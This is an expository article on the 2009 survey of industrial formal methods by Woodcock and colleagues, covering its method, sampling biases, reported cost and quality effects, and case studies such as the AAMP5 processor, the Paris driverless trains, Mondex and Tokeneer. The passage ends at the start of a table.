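# "Formal Methods: Practice and Experience" (2009), the survey by Woodcock, Larsen, Bicarregui and Fitzgerald

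## What formal methods are and how the 2009 survey was made

*Formal Methods: Practice and Experience* (2009) surveys the industrial use of formal methods, which are mathematically based techniques, usually with supporting tools, for describing or checking a hardware or software system. The computer scientists Jim Woodcock, Peter Gorm Larsen, Juan Bicarregui and John Fitzgerald collected reports on 62 industrial projects and published the survey in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys*. It also reviews earlier surveys and describes selected projects at greater length.

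### Specification, proof and testing

A program that receives two whole numbers, x and y, and returns the larger is enough to introduce the main terms. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do, with no commitment to how it does it. If r stands for the number returned, the specification here is that, for every x and y:

r ≥ x, and r ≥ y, and (r = x or r = y).

The last condition is easy to forget. Without it, a program that added the absolute values of x and y would qualify, even though it returns 8 for 3 and 5.

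One program for the task reads: if x ≥ y, return x; otherwise return y. Code verification is the attempt to prove that a program like this meets its specification. (Formal verification is the wider term, and also covers proofs about designs and models.) In the method that Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed in the late 1960s, the programmer attaches mathematical assertions to points in the program. From these come proof obligations, the logical statements that must hold if the program is to count as correct. The example has one for each branch:

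- If x ≥ y, then x ≥ x, and x ≥ y, and (x = x or x = y).
- If x < y, then y ≥ x, and y ≥ y, and (y = x or y = y).

Both follow from elementary facts about order, and they cover every pair of numbers at once.

Tests cannot do this, because two 32-bit integers can form about 18 billion billion pairs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need some 585 years to try them all. Testers therefore choose a sample, which can miss a fault. Suppose the programmer had compared the numbers by subtraction, returning x if x − y ≥ 0 and y otherwise. This works on the values that most people would think of trying. But if x is 2,000,000,000 and y is −2,000,000,000, the difference is too large for a signed 32-bit integer. On a machine whose arithmetic wraps around, the result is negative and the program returns the smaller number. Hall (1990) argued in *Seven Myths of Formal Methods* that no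 amount of testing can establish a universal statement such as "the system will never lose a message", though reasoning about a specification can.

The subtraction program also shows a limit of proof. Someone who treated x and y as unbounded mathematical integers would easily verify it, but it would still fail on the real machine. According to Hall, a proof shows that one formal statement follows from another. How well the formal model matches the running system depends on the programming language, the operating system and the hardware. The specification may also be wrong.

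Hall thought it infeasible to write the code first and prove it correct afterwards for anything but the smallest programs. The alternative is refinement, in which developers turn an abstract specification into a more concrete design in steps and prove at each step that the design keeps the required behaviour. For example, the specification of the larger number might become a decision to compare the inputs and select one, then the conditional statement above, then machine instructions. Developers on several of the surveyed projects wrote their specifications in the mathematical languages Z and B. B also supports code generation.

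Tools differ in how much they can do without human help. A model checker automatically searches all states of a model for a violation of a stated property. If the example is reduced to three-bit signed numbers, which run from −4 to 3, there are only 64 input pairs, and a model checker would quickly find the fault in the subtraction program, which is that 3 minus −2 is 5 but wraps around to −3. The engineer gets a concrete counterexample without constructing a proof. The difficulty is that the number of states multiplies with every added variable, even though modern model checkers can avoid listing states one by one.

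A theorem prover, by contrast, finds or checks logical proofs, with or without human guidance, and can settle the two obligations above for all integers. Woodcock and colleagues describe a trade-off between automation and the complexity of the analysis. Static analysers are at the more automated end, and scan millions of lines of code for likely defects such as using a variable before it has a value. Theorem provers are at the other end, and can attempt any conjecture in a given logic but may need an expert to guide them.

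### The dispute before 2009

Hall worked at Praxis, a British software company that used formal methods commercially, and he complained that most of what people said about them was unsupported. One of his seven myths was the enthusiasts' belief that formal methods could guarantee perfect software. The others were mostly sceptics' beliefs: that the methods were all about proving programs correct, suited only safety-critical systems, required highly trained mathematicians, raised costs, put off clients and had no place in real projects. Hall replied that most of the benefit comes from writing the specification, which requires only set theory and elementary logic. His main example was a set of software-engineering tools with about 58,000 lines of code and a 340-page Z specification, which the team built without doing any proofs. Hall reported productivity well above the company's usual estimate,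 but he conceded that nobody had cost figures for the same software built both with and without a well-established formal method.

In the next attempt, in 1992, Austin and Parkin of Britain's National Physical Laboratory sent 800 questionnaires to a wider group to find out why industry had been slow to accept formal methods. Lines (2021) reports in *Formal Methods: The National Physical Laboratory's Experiences* that 89% of respondents would consider using the methods for specification and 39% for proofs. The barrier they named most often was the lack of tools (43%). Woodcock and colleagues say that 126 responses were analysed, but this appears to be slightly too high, since the 126 in Lines's table includes 15 discarded questionnaires. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), whose own later survey had 216 participants, give 111 in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*.

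Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, instead examined 12 industrial cases in depth, using interviews, questionnaires and the literature. Canada's nuclear regulator and two United States government bodies supported the work. They concluded that the methods were maturing and had proved usable on significant systems, although none exceeded about 300,000 lines of code. Their first case, Hall's own project, illustrates how hard such evidence is to interpret. The finished product seemed less troublesome than usual, but they could not tell whether this was due to the formal specification, object-oriented programming or a talented team.

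Opinion remained divided. Robert Glass wrote in 1996 that academics thought formal methods were certain to spread eventually, while working programmers thought the methods were irrelevant to them. ERCIM News (1998), a European research newsletter, described a vicious circle in which companies did not adopt the methods because they considered them unproven, and low uptake held back the tools that might have persuaded them. Robin Bloomfield and Dan Craigen reviewed research programmes, conferences and application areas in 1999 and found that formal methods were used significantly in critical systems but had generally failed to spread further. They also thought that advocates had oversold the methods.

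These studies are difficult to combine. Austin and Parkin had many opinions but little detail about particular projects, while Craigen and colleagues had detail about only a dozen. For the 2009 survey, Woodcock and colleagues aimed to gather details about more projects by asking the same questions about each one.

### The Verified Software Initiative

The survey was also part of a research campaign. In 2003 Hoare proposed the "verifying compiler" as a grand challenge for computer science. A compiler translates a program into a form that a machine can run, and Hoare's would also check that the program was correct. As the proposal gained supporters, it grew into an international programme, the Verified Software Initiative, which its organisers launched at a conference in 2008.

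A central part of the programme was the Verified Software Repository. Its planners expected it to hold hundreds of programs, totalling several million lines of code, with their specifications, designs and test cases. One or more tools would check each program, and every claim of correctness would come with a plain statement of the proof's assumptions and limits. Programs could be verified to different degrees, so one might enter the collection with a proof that it avoids a single kind of error, such as writing past the end of a memory buffer. Researchers would then prove more about it over time, ideally its complete behaviour. Seven pilot projects were to start the collection, among them a file system for space missions, the software of a cardiac pacemaker and a Microsoft hypervisor, which lets several operating systems share one computer.

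Woodcock and colleagues present the repository as a response to what they saw as the field's lack of substantial technical and cost-benefit evidence. Their own work in the field made them unusually well placed to find people who had used formal methods, and it gave them a stake in what those people would report. Woodcock and Bicarregui had written with Hoare about the repository in 2006, and Woodcock had co-written a textbook on Z. Larsen and Fitzgerald had helped to develop and publicise the tools for VDM, another specification language, which one of the survey's highlighted projects used. Hoare was also a guest editor of the journal issue in which the survey appeared.

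### The questionnaire and the sample

The authors issued an open invitation to as many communities as they could reach, and looked for projects in the published literature, on mailing lists and among their own contacts. They used a structured questionnaire to collect data on 62 projects between November 2007 and December 2008. People who had worked on the projects supplied the answers for 56 of them, and the authors completed the other six questionnaires from published accounts. Anyone with experience of several projects filled in a separate form for each.

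An earlier draft of the paper, *Verification and Formal Methods* (2009), gives the fullest account of the questions. Respondents chose the application area and the type of software from prepared lists and named any certification standards that applied. They gave the project's dates, its size and the make-up of the team, and listed the methods, notations and tools used at each stage of development. They said whether they had been able to assess the effect of formal methods on time, cost and quality, and whether that effect was positive, neutral or negative. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that the use of formal methods had succeeded, that the techniques suited the task and that the tools were adequate for it. Respondents were asked for metrics "if possible", so they could report an improvement without any measurements to support it.

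The table combines figures from the authors' version of the survey with the counts in *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, a short companion paper by the same four people. KLOC means a thousand lines of code.

| Feature | Projects in the sample |
|---|---|
| Largest sectors | Transport 16, finance 12, defence 9, telecommunications 7, office and administration 5 |
| Period | 1980s: 2; 1990s: 23; 2000–2008: 37 |
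| Size, where stated | Roughly equal shares of 1–10, 10–100 and 100–1,000 KLOC |
| Team's earlier experience of the techniques | Considerable 40%, some 45%, none 22% (mixed teams appear more than once) |
| Training during the project | None 33%, some 54%, considerable 5% |

Only half of the respondents stated the size of their software, so each size band has about ten projects. Europe had the most projects, followed by North America. About 30% of responses mentioned a certification standard, such as IEC 61508 for safety-related electronic systems, so most of the teams apparently used formal methods without a certifier requiring them.

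The figures on experience matter most for interpreting the results, because they show that the sample mostly covers people who had already learned formal methods. Half of the teams that reported no expertise also had members who knew the techniques, so only about one project in nine was staffed entirely by newcomers. The results may not apply to a company without experienced staff.

Bicarregui and colleagues state that their review "is not a statistical survey" and gives no basis for general inferences about the use of formal methods. They suspected that the replies favoured the communities they knew best, and they mention model checking as an area with few contributions. Yet 51% of the projects from the 2000s had used model checking, against 13% of those from the 1990s. Perhaps the missing contributors were specialists who mainly use model checking, while many of the teams that did reply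 used it alongside other techniques. The size of the increase is also uncertain. The earlier draft, with 54 projects, showed a rise from 14% to 59%, and adding eight projects lowered the 2000s figure by eight percentage points.

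## What the 62 projects reported about benefits and obstacles

Most people who worked on the 62 projects thought that formal methods had improved the software, but fewer than half reported any change in its cost. The authors' version of the survey by Woodcock and colleagues gives these figures:

| Effect on | Better | Worse | No effect or no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Cost | 37% | 7% | 56% |
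| Quality | 92% | 0% | 8% |

Satisfaction was high. Of those who answered, 61% strongly agreed that their project had used formal methods successfully, and another 34% agreed. About 95% thought the techniques suited the task. Ratings of the tools were slightly lower, with 84% agreeing that they were adequate and 9% disagreeing. For future projects, 75% said they would use a similar method again, and the other 25% said they possibly would.

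### Time and cost

Woodcock and colleagues write that, of the projects that expressed a view on cost, five times as many reported lower costs as higher ones, or about 23 projects against 4. The ratio is correct, but it leaves out the other 35 or so projects. The counts are approximate because neither 7% nor 12% of 62 projects is a whole number, probably because a few respondents skipped these questions.

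For those projects, the published chart combines two answers, "no effect" and "no data". If all of them had saved money without anybody measuring it, the share with savings would be 93%. If none had, it would be 37%. Costs could also have risen in as many as 63% of the projects, which would reverse the headline result. Any projects where costs were known to have stayed the same would narrow these ranges, but there were probably few of them. According to the survey, a majority of projects had no data on relative time and costs, so costs could be known to have stayed the same in only about 6%. By the same reasoning, the share of projects that saved time is between 35% and 88%.

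The cost figures also changed a great deal while Woodcock and colleagues were writing the paper. Their earlier draft, which covered 54 projects, reported lower costs for 4%, higher costs for 6%, and no effect or no data for 90%. Only about two projects had reported savings. Even if all eight projects added later had saved money, the total would have been ten, so a dozen or so of the original projects must have moved into the "better" column. The later text does not explain why. Woodcock and colleagues may have gone back to the respondents, reinterpreted the written comments or corrected a mistake in the draft. The cost result is therefore the least secure of the three, since the time figures moved only from 30% better to 35% and the quality figures stayed the same.

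The written comments show more clearly where time and money went. Several respondents said that writing the specification had lengthened the early part of the project. One thought the team had recovered a modest increase "many times over during system integration and testing", while another said only that the long specification phase might have saved time later. A respondent whose costs had risen attributed this mainly to incomplete information about what the software was supposed to do. The only expensive part of verifying the code was annotating it with preconditions and postconditions, which state what must hold before and after each piece of code runs. Another team became much more productive once its tool could generate code from specifications.

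### What self-report and recruitment do to the results

Judging whether a method saved money or improved quality requires comparing the project with how it would have gone without the method, but very few teams had anything to compare it with. One exception was the floating-point unit of the Transputer, a microprocessor made by Inmos, which had a conventional development running alongside the formal one. Most respondents had to imagine the alternative. One estimated that design had taken about 10% more effort than usual and presumed that maintenance costs had fallen drastically, but admitted that this rested on "hypothetically assumed fault rates of software developed conventionally".

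The same problem affects the 92% figure for quality, and respondents also meant different things by quality. The most common reason they gave for an improvement was the detection of faults (36%), followed by better design (12%), greater confidence in correctness (10%) and better understanding (10%). A team can count the faults it finds, but its greater confidence could be misplaced.

In drafts of the paper, Woodcock and his colleagues also warned of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire contains, and of social bias, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. Respondents rated three statements, all favourable to formal methods. Still, 9% disagreed that their tools had coped, so people were not simply agreeing with everything, though criticising a tool is presumably easier than calling one's own project a failure.

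Recruitment could distort the results even if every reply were accurate. Suppose formal methods had raised costs as often as they lowered them, but people with savings to report were five times as likely to fill in the questionnaire. The replies would then show the same ratio of five to one. Woodcock and colleagues expected people who saw no value in the methods to be under-represented, and their paper describes the kind of project such people might have reported. The avionics company Rockwell Collins tried the specification language RAISE on a small operating-system kernel, but its engineers found the language too complex and had no tools for developing proofs. Woodcock and colleagues call this project unsuccessful, yet no respondent to the survey disagreed that the use of formal methods in their own project had succeeded.

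Woodcock and colleagues introduce their work as "the most comprehensive survey ever published", which they soften in the conclusion to "perhaps the most comprehensive review ever made". This may well be right about the number of projects described in a common format, since Craigen and colleagues had covered only 12. But a large sample can still be unrepresentative, and the warning by Bicarregui and colleagues that the review supports no general inferences is a better guide to its use. Woodcock and colleagues became less explicit about this limitation as they revised the longer paper. In one early draft they wrote that it was "impossible to generalise the conclusions", and in the next that it was impossible to do so "too widely". In the later version they say only that the way they invited people may have biased the sample.

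The results also cover uses of formal methods other than proof. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, point out that the projects in the 2009 survey had applied formal methods "to some degree" and had not necessarily verified any code. The developers of the storm surge barrier that protects Rotterdam, for example, wrote a specification in Z and used a model checker on the design, but did not formally verify the code. The replies do show that dozens of industrial teams completed projects with some use of formal methods and were glad they had used them.

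### The rise of model checking

The use of model checking rose from 13% to 51% of projects, or from about 3 of 23 to 19 of 37, and this measure does not depend on anyone's opinion of the outcome. Woodcock and colleagues applied Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small samples, and obtained p = 0.003. If the decade made no difference to the use of model checking, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about three times in a thousand. The researchers found no significant changes in the use of proof, refinement, execution of specifications or test generation. Testing several techniques raises the odds of a false positive, but a p-value of 0.003 is small enough to survive a correction for five tests.

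The test cannot correct for who replied, however, and that bias may have differed between decades. Recent projects were easier to find, and someone answering in 2008 about a project from 1993 was likely to belong to a community the authors had long known. If the survey had missed model-checking specialists equally in both decades, the two percentages would be too low but the rise would still be real. With just five more model-checking projects from the 1990s, however, that decade's share would have been 8 out of 28, and by the same test the rise would no longer have been significant at the 5% level.

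Apart from the survey data, there are reasons to believe that the use of model checking increased somewhat. Woodcock and his colleagues estimate that a typical desktop computer became about 10,000 times as powerful over the two decades, which directly helps a search through millions of states. Model checkers also disrupt existing ways of working less than a new design method does. An increase is therefore credible, but its size could be quite different outside this sample.

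### Obstacles to adoption

About a quarter of the projects named the lack of robust, commercially supported tools as a barrier. This is compatible with 84% of respondents saying that their tools had coped, because a specialist can get good results from a research prototype that no company would want to depend on for years. According to Woodcock and colleagues, the missing features were often mundane: version control, support for several programming languages, help for engineers working together on one model, and prompt answers to questions. One respondent said that the tools were not usable "by mere mortals". Another wanted answers in seconds or minutes, from inside the design tools that developers already had. A third respondent was happy to have no tool, because the team could then adapt its notation to its readers.

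Some difficulties were more fundamental. One respondent considered model checking mature enough to be standard practice for critical systems with a finite number of states, but found both model checking and theorem proving much harder for large models with a lot of numerical calculation.

Woodcock and his colleagues prefer to remedy this by hiding the mathematics inside ordinary development tools. Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier, for instance, checks whether a driver, the software that controls a device, calls the operating system's functions in a permitted order. Its underlying technology has found many bugs in Windows drivers. They borrow a comparison with early radio sets, which had dozens of controls and required operators to understand how radio reception worked.

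Respondents also mentioned a shortage of skills. Training can overcome this, at least for a company prepared to pay for it. FeliCa Networks, a Japanese company that makes chips for mobile phone payments, put 50 to 60 people on a project using the specification language VDM++, which none of them knew at the start. They took a VDM++ course taught in Japanese, and an outside consultant helped them throughout the project, which lasted more than three years.

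Attitudes may be harder to change. One respondent described many developers as "builders" who did not want to specify everything, and another pointed to the lack of visible progress early on. Formal methods specialists also drew criticism for caring more about properties and refinement than about constructing something. On a project for the Paris commuter railway, the signalling engineers were unfamiliar with the B specification, so the team had to write a French description of it by hand.

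Respondents thought formal methods were expensive to start using, although the cost can fall sharply with repeated use. Three-quarters of them intended to use formal methods again, but Bicarregui and colleagues noticed that very few publications described a second use. Either companies did not report their later projects or those projects never happened. The lack of cost records is more damaging as a result, because a manager facing a high initial cost would particularly want to know how costs changed in later projects. Some companies may have kept their figures confidential, but Bicarregui and colleagues were surprised by how many respondents did not know them.

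Everyone who reported these obstacles had used formal methods despite them. A manager who considered the methods and rejected them had no project to report, and might have named different obstacles.

### Whether evidence of defects can replace evidence of cost

Woodcock and colleagues argue that the missing cost figures may matter less than they seem to. They say companies choose development methods by weighing risks, so convincing evidence that a method finds defects with few false alarms can be "at least as powerful as a quantitative cost argument". Bicarregui and colleagues go further and conjecture that advocates would do better to emphasise reduced risk than to argue about cost.

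Three-quarters of the respondents intended to use a similar method again, although most had no data on what it had cost. A draft of the survey suggested that they were responding to a perceived gain in quality rather than to value for money. They had already seen the methods at work, so their reasons for continuing may not persuade a manager who has yet to start.

Evidence about defects is easier to collect because it does not require a second project for comparison. FeliCa Networks recorded 440 defects in its requirements and specifications and attributed the discovery of 278 of them (63%) directly to the use of VDM++. Engineers found 162 of these by reviewing the model and 116 by running tests on it. The same people might also have found some of the 162 by reading an ordinary specification with equal care. The company said it found more errors early on than in similar projects, which is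 a useful but loose comparison.

Rockwell Collins devised a better test by planting two very subtle errors in the microcode of its AAMP5 processor, the low-level instructions that control the chip, and sending the code to the research institute SRI International for verification. SRI found both, using a systematic process that could have missed them only if somebody had failed to carry out the proofs. Two errors are a small sample, but companies could repeat the experiment with more errors and give the same code to testers to see which defects only the proofs caught.

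Even with this result, Rockwell Collins's biggest problem with the AAMP5 work was that it had cost too much. Its engineers knew that a repeat would be much cheaper but not by how much, so they did a second verification project to find out. The survey's claim that evidence of defects can get a manager's attention is probably right. But a manager who accepts that proof finds defects must still decide whether spending the same money on testing or review would remove more of them, so the cost figures are still necessary.

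### Later surveys

The four authors planned to repeat their review every five years. Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2013), in *Industrial Deployment of Formal Methods*, extended it to 98 projects and again considered the usability of tools and the quality of the evidence on costs and benefits. The chapter is from Romanovsky and Thomas (2013), *Industrial Deployment of System Engineering Methods*, a book about the four-year European project DEPLOY, in which companies including Siemens and Bosch tried the formal method Event-B. Drawing on DEPLOY, Bicarregui and colleagues also advised choosing a notation that suits the problem and keeping track of which requirement each part of a model represents. The 36 additional projects make the catalogue more useful, but they do not remove the original bias towards willing respondents.

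Gleirscher and Marmsoler surveyed professionals rather than projects. The 216 who replied considered formal methods useful but not easy to use, and they increasingly intended to apply them in industry. The main challenges were scalability, skills and education, which largely match the complaints from 2009. These intentions may not lead to projects, as the scarcity of published second uses had already suggested.

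*Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* covers 31 people from nine American organisations, a smaller but more varied group that includes customers and certification authorities in aerospace as well as contractors. They named education, tools and the industrial environment (contracts, schedules and staff changes) as the main barriers. The main remedies they proposed were education, better-integrated tools and evidence of the benefits. This partly supports the view of Woodcock and colleagues that evidence would help, although the participants evidently did not expect evidence to be enough without trained people and usable tools.

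Basile and colleagues set out to complement the 2009 survey with a questionnaire about the railway industry alone. They gave it to academics and practitioners at a 2017 conference on formal methods for rail systems, so they too mostly reached people who were already interested in formal methods.

For *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (2025), Chiari, Camilli and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners at companies, including Philips and the chip-equipment maker ASML, that use the commercial tool Dezyne. Dezyne comes close to what the respondent who wanted quick answers had in mind. Engineers describe the parts of a system in a language similar to ordinary programming languages, and the tool translates the description into a formal model, checks it automatically and generates C or C++ code. In the paper's example, a simplified cruise control, Dezyne proves in a few seconds that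 the throttle control is never active while the driver is pressing a pedal. The proof assumes that components written outside Dezyne behave as their interfaces describe.

The interviewees said Dezyne had helped make their software correct without much disruption to their work. They dealt with large systems by dividing them into components, but still found it hard to express complex algorithms in a form the tool could verify. All seven worked at companies that had already adopted Dezyne, so their accounts cannot show how often such adoption succeeds, and one of the paper's five authors works for the company that sells it. The interviews are better evidence of how engineers deal with large systems than of how often size causes problems.

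Huang and colleagues looked for systems that had been both formally verified and put into use. Replies to their questionnaire covered 20 systems, 10 of which they considered relevant, and they found the rest of their 32 systems through the literature and other contacts. They give the effort in person-years for 24 of the 32, which is much more complete than the 2009 survey's data on cost. The figures range from three months for a conference-management system to 250 person-years for the software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They cover only the effort teams spent, so they don't show how much testing or repair the verification saved.

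## What it cost to prove systems correct, the first time and later

Most respondents had no cost figures, so Woodcock and colleagues based their economic argument on a few projects they described in detail. They argue that a first use of formal methods is expensive but produces skills, tools and proved theorems that later projects in the same domain can reuse. A second or third use may therefore cost a tenth as much. They compare this with sequencing the human genome, which cost $4 billion the first time and, by 2009, about $4,000 for an individual.

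The comparison is loose, because sequencing laboratories repeat much the same task with better machines, while every new system needs a new proof. It also mixes savings from better tools, which are available to any company that can obtain the tools, with savings from experience, which only an experienced team gets. A manager deciding whether to start would want to know how much of the fall in cost came from each.

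### The Rockwell Collins processors

The tenfold figure comes from Rockwell Collins. Its AAMP5 processor, intended for uses such as cockpit displays, has 209 instructions, and a short sequence of microcode carries out each one. With NASA funding, the company and SRI International wrote two descriptions of the processor in the language of PVS, SRI's theorem prover. One covers what an instruction does to the memory and registers that a programmer can see. The other covers how data moves between hardware components in each clock cycle.

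Miller and Srivas (1995), in *Formal Verification of the AAMP5 Microprocessor*, explain how a proof connects the two descriptions. Let s be a detailed state of the hardware and A(s) the programmer's view of it. If the microcode for instruction F consists of the steps f₁ to fₙ, the team had to prove, for every state s in which the instruction can start:

A(fₙ(…f₂(f₁(s))…)) = F(A(s)).

Running the microcode and then taking the programmer's view must give the same result as applying the specification of F directly. This was difficult to prove for the AAMP5 because it starts an instruction before the previous one has stored its results, so A must take some values from a later clock cycle. The processor can also pause for an unpredictable time while waiting for memory. The team proved general facts about these pauses once and used them for every instruction.

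| AAMP5 activity | Hours |
|---|---|
| Specifying the programmer's view | 1,155 |
| Specifying the hardware | 1,119 |
| Working out the correctness conditions | 320 |
| Building reusable proof material | 240 |
| Proving individual instructions | 240 |
| Management and training | 316 |
| Total | 3,390 |

Miller, in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, divides the total hours by the 11 instructions proved and gets 308 hours per instruction. But two-thirds of the time went on specifications that covered far more than those 11. Proving the instructions themselves took about 22 hours each. The first instruction of a new class took four or five days, and each later one in that class took up to a day.

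Writing the specifications also exposed two real errors in the microcode, both in the handling of stack overflow, before Rockwell Collins made the first chips. The proofs then exposed the two errors that the company had planted, both in the calculation of memory addresses. One was a real earlier mistake that ordinary checks had missed and that engineers had noticed only when running programs on an early chip. The proofs revealed no other errors in the microcode, so the project found its new errors by writing the specifications, as Hall would have expected.

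For the second project, Rockwell Collins, SRI and NASA chose a smaller processor, the AAMP-FV. Miller and Srivas, in *The AAMP5/AAMP-FV Project*, attributed much of the earlier expense to applying an experimental method for the first time. Miller reports that the team proved 57 of the 80 instructions at about 38 hours each, an eighth of the AAMP5 figure. (Woodcock and colleagues give 54 instructions.)

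If both averages include all project hours, the AAMP-FV took about 2,170 hours and the AAMP5 about 3,390. The total fell by only about a third, so most of the eightfold improvement comes from dividing it among five times as many instructions. If the AAMP5 team had continued until it had proved 57 instructions, its average would have fallen to 66 hours at a day for each extra instruction, or to 92 at five days each. The hours per instruction would therefore have fallen by at least 70% without a second project, provided the extra instructions were no harder than those already proved. On this estimate, the AAMP-FV project needed roughly half the hours per instruction that the AAMP5 project would have needed to prove the same number.

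Even the halving was only partly due to experience. The AAMP-FV, which Rockwell Collins never manufactured, was designed to be easy to verify. It did not overlap its instructions and would have needed only a fifth as many transistors. Miller mentions the simpler proofs but also credits the reuse of libraries and proof strategies, and the designers' knowledge of PVS, which was now good enough for them to write the specifications themselves. The simpler design and the experience would both help to explain why specification took 268 hours instead of 2,274.

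Experience helped less with the harder instructions. Proof techniques from the AAMP5 no longer worked on them, and the team had to invent new ones, which caused unexpected delays. The team left 23 or 26 of the 80 instructions unproved, depending on which count is right, and these would probably have taken more work than the average.

In its later AAMP7G project, the company tackled a different problem with a different theorem prover. Engineers used ACL2 to prove that programs in separate partitions of the processor could affect each other only where the security policy allowed it. Developing the new libraries they needed was the most expensive part, and Miller thinks the project was probably the most expensive of the company's verification projects. Later projects reused the libraries at much lower cost. Woodcock and colleagues cite Rockwell Collins for savings on the "second and third use",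 but those savings evidently depend on working on similar problems with the same tools.

The AAMP5 proofs also added expense, since they did not replace any of the normal checks. Miller and Srivas doubted that proof would eliminate testing on later processors in the family, because the company already had large libraries of tests that cost very little to run.

### Driverless trains in Paris

The survey describes a longer series of projects on Parisian railways. In 1989 engineers delivered SACEM, a train-control system for a commuter line. It had 21,000 lines of code, and they specified and verified the 63% that they considered safety-critical. Validating the whole system took about 100 person-years, which included much work besides proof.

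Two driverless systems followed, Line 14 of the Métro in 1998 and a shuttle at Roissy airport in 2007. In both, developers used B to refine a specification until a tool could translate it into the programming language Ada. Each refinement step produced proof obligations. The prover settled most of them automatically, and people guided it through the rest in what are called interactive proofs. Abrial (2007), who created B, compares the two systems in *Formal Methods: Theory Becoming Practice*. The table adds the number of interactive proofs, calculated from his percentages.

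| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Proofs | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Interactive share | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Interactive proofs | about 2,250 | about 1,440 |
| Interactive effort, in person-months | 7.1 | 4.6 |

Abrial calculated the proof effort for both systems by assuming that one person completes 15 interactive proofs a day and works 21 days a month. Both systems therefore have a ratio of about one person-month for every 315 interactive proofs, and the figures cannot show whether people became faster at proving.

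The shuttle needed 36% fewer interactive proofs, those requiring a person, than the earlier system, although it had 84% more Ada code. If the interactive share had stayed at 8.1%, the shuttle would have needed about 3,530 such proofs, which would have taken 11.2 person-months at the assumed rate. Abrial credits the reduction to a semi-automatic refinement tool. The manufacturer says the tool also saved a lot of time in building the detailed model. The measurable saving came from automation, although experience may have helped the engineers write models that the prover could handle.

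Interactive proof was probably a small part of the total cost, since the table leaves out the time spent writing more than 100,000 lines of B for each system. Unlike Rockwell Collins, the developers also saved on testing. They did no unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and relied on tests of larger parts of the system, which all passed. Woodcock and colleagues say that omitting unit tests reduced overall costs significantly, but do not say by how much.

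Reuse also caused trouble at Roissy. The engineers adapted their requirements document from one for an airport shuttle in Chicago, and discovered some of the resulting problems only when they built the formal model.

### Mondex and Tokeneer

In the 1990s, National Westminster Bank and the software house Platform Seven developed Mondex, a smart card for electronic cash. A weakness in the card could have let people counterfeit money, so Platform Seven sought a security certificate at level E6, one of the highest then available. The certificate required formal models of the security policy and the design, and a proof that the design obeyed the policy. Under the policy, no payment could create value and all value had to be accounted for, even if a card lost power during a payment.

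The contractor, Logica, easily described the design in Z. It was much harder to find a policy model that captured the security properties and could be shown to match the design. A very small change to the design would have helped, but Platform Seven was too far into the implementation to make it. Logica wrote the 200-page proof by hand to control costs. The proof exposed a flaw in a minor protocol. Logica showed how an attacker could exploit it, and Platform Seven then changed the design. Later testing found no errors in the parts Logica had treated formally.

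Eight research groups returned to Mondex in 2006. Putting the original Z proofs through a theorem prover, work in which Woodcock took part, cost 10% of the original development cost. Woodcock and colleagues conclude that the decision to work by hand had been too cautious, but this does not follow for the 1990s, when computers were slower and provers weaker. The researchers also started with a corrected design and a finished proof, so they did not have to repeat the difficult search for a policy model. The result is good evidence that machine-checking a known proof can be affordable, but weaker evidence of what it costs to find one. Nearly all the groups needed similar effort despite using different methods, so the choice of notation probably mattered little.

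Tokeneer controls entry to a secure room by checking a visitor's smart card and a biometric such as a fingerprint. In 2003 Praxis redeveloped part of it for the US National Security Agency. Praxis had recently used formal methods on another smart-card system, so this was a repeated use, but the earlier project was not comparable. Three people working part-time over nine months spent 260 person-days on the redevelopment. The core contained 9,939 lines of SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for high-integrity software. SPARK's tools generate proof obligations.

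Specification and design took 70 days, and writing and proving the core code took 75. At the rate Praxis reports, 203 lines a day, coding would have taken 49 of those 75 days, leaving about 26 for proof, a tenth of the total. The published total excludes testing by an independent team. The developers estimated that testing should represent about 25% of the effort instead of the recorded 4%, which would raise the total to roughly 330 days.

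The independent testers found only two omissions from the user manual. Two software defects have emerged since delivery, one of them through a later inspection of the code. The other was in a calculation that multiplied a number of seconds, read from a file, by ten to convert it to tenths of a second. A large enough number would overflow. If the integers have 32 bits, this happens above 214,748,364 seconds, or nearly seven years.

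Praxis had generated proof obligations for other run-time errors but not for overflow, because its tools were not good enough at proving the conditions involved. After improving the tools, the company generated the obligations again, found one it could not prove, and traced it to this defect, which no test or earlier analysis had revealed. The original proofs were correct but did not cover the fault.

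### Comparisons with conventional development

Inmos began developing the Transputer's floating-point unit conventionally in 1986, then started a formal development in parallel when it realised how many months of testing the conventional version would need. The formal version was ready at least three months sooner, and Inmos estimated that each month of delay cost $1 million. This is the survey's best evidence of a saving, but it is a single comparison, and Woodcock and colleagues do not report the cost of either development.

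Rockwell Collins later ran a more deliberate comparison on flight-control software for an unmanned Lockheed Martin aircraft. Starting from the same requirements, one team tested the software and another checked 62 properties with a model checker. Miller reports that the model-checking team found 12 errors, while the testers took almost 50% more time and found none. He acknowledges that the testing was not comprehensive. Lockheed Martin also put none of the 12 errors in the two grades that can affect flight safety. The experiment still helps answer whether a company would achieve more by spending the same money on testing.

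### Using formal methods on part of a system

Many companies limit the cost by using formal methods selectively. Woodcock and colleagues compare this with shipbuilding, in which engineers pay most attention to the rivets below the waterline. "Lightweight" formal methods can mean applying fully formal techniques to selected parts or properties of a system, or writing careful proofs that people can read and could formalise later if necessary. Woodcock and colleagues found that many recent industrial applications used a lightweight approach.

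The developers of the Rotterdam storm surge barrier concentrated on the subsystem that decides when to close and reopen it, and thought refinement infeasible for a system with 200,000 lines of operational code. FeliCa Networks covered 82% of its VDM++ model with tests and inspected the rest by hand, but did not prove the code of its payment chip. Airbus used SCADE, a design tool with a formal basis, to generate 70% of the code for an A340 project. Esterel, which sells SCADE, reports large productivity gains. None of these projects gives a cost for proving code, although they may be closer to what most companies would consider.

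### What the proofs covered

The published costs paid for different kinds of assurance:

| Project | What the team proved | What it assumed or left out |
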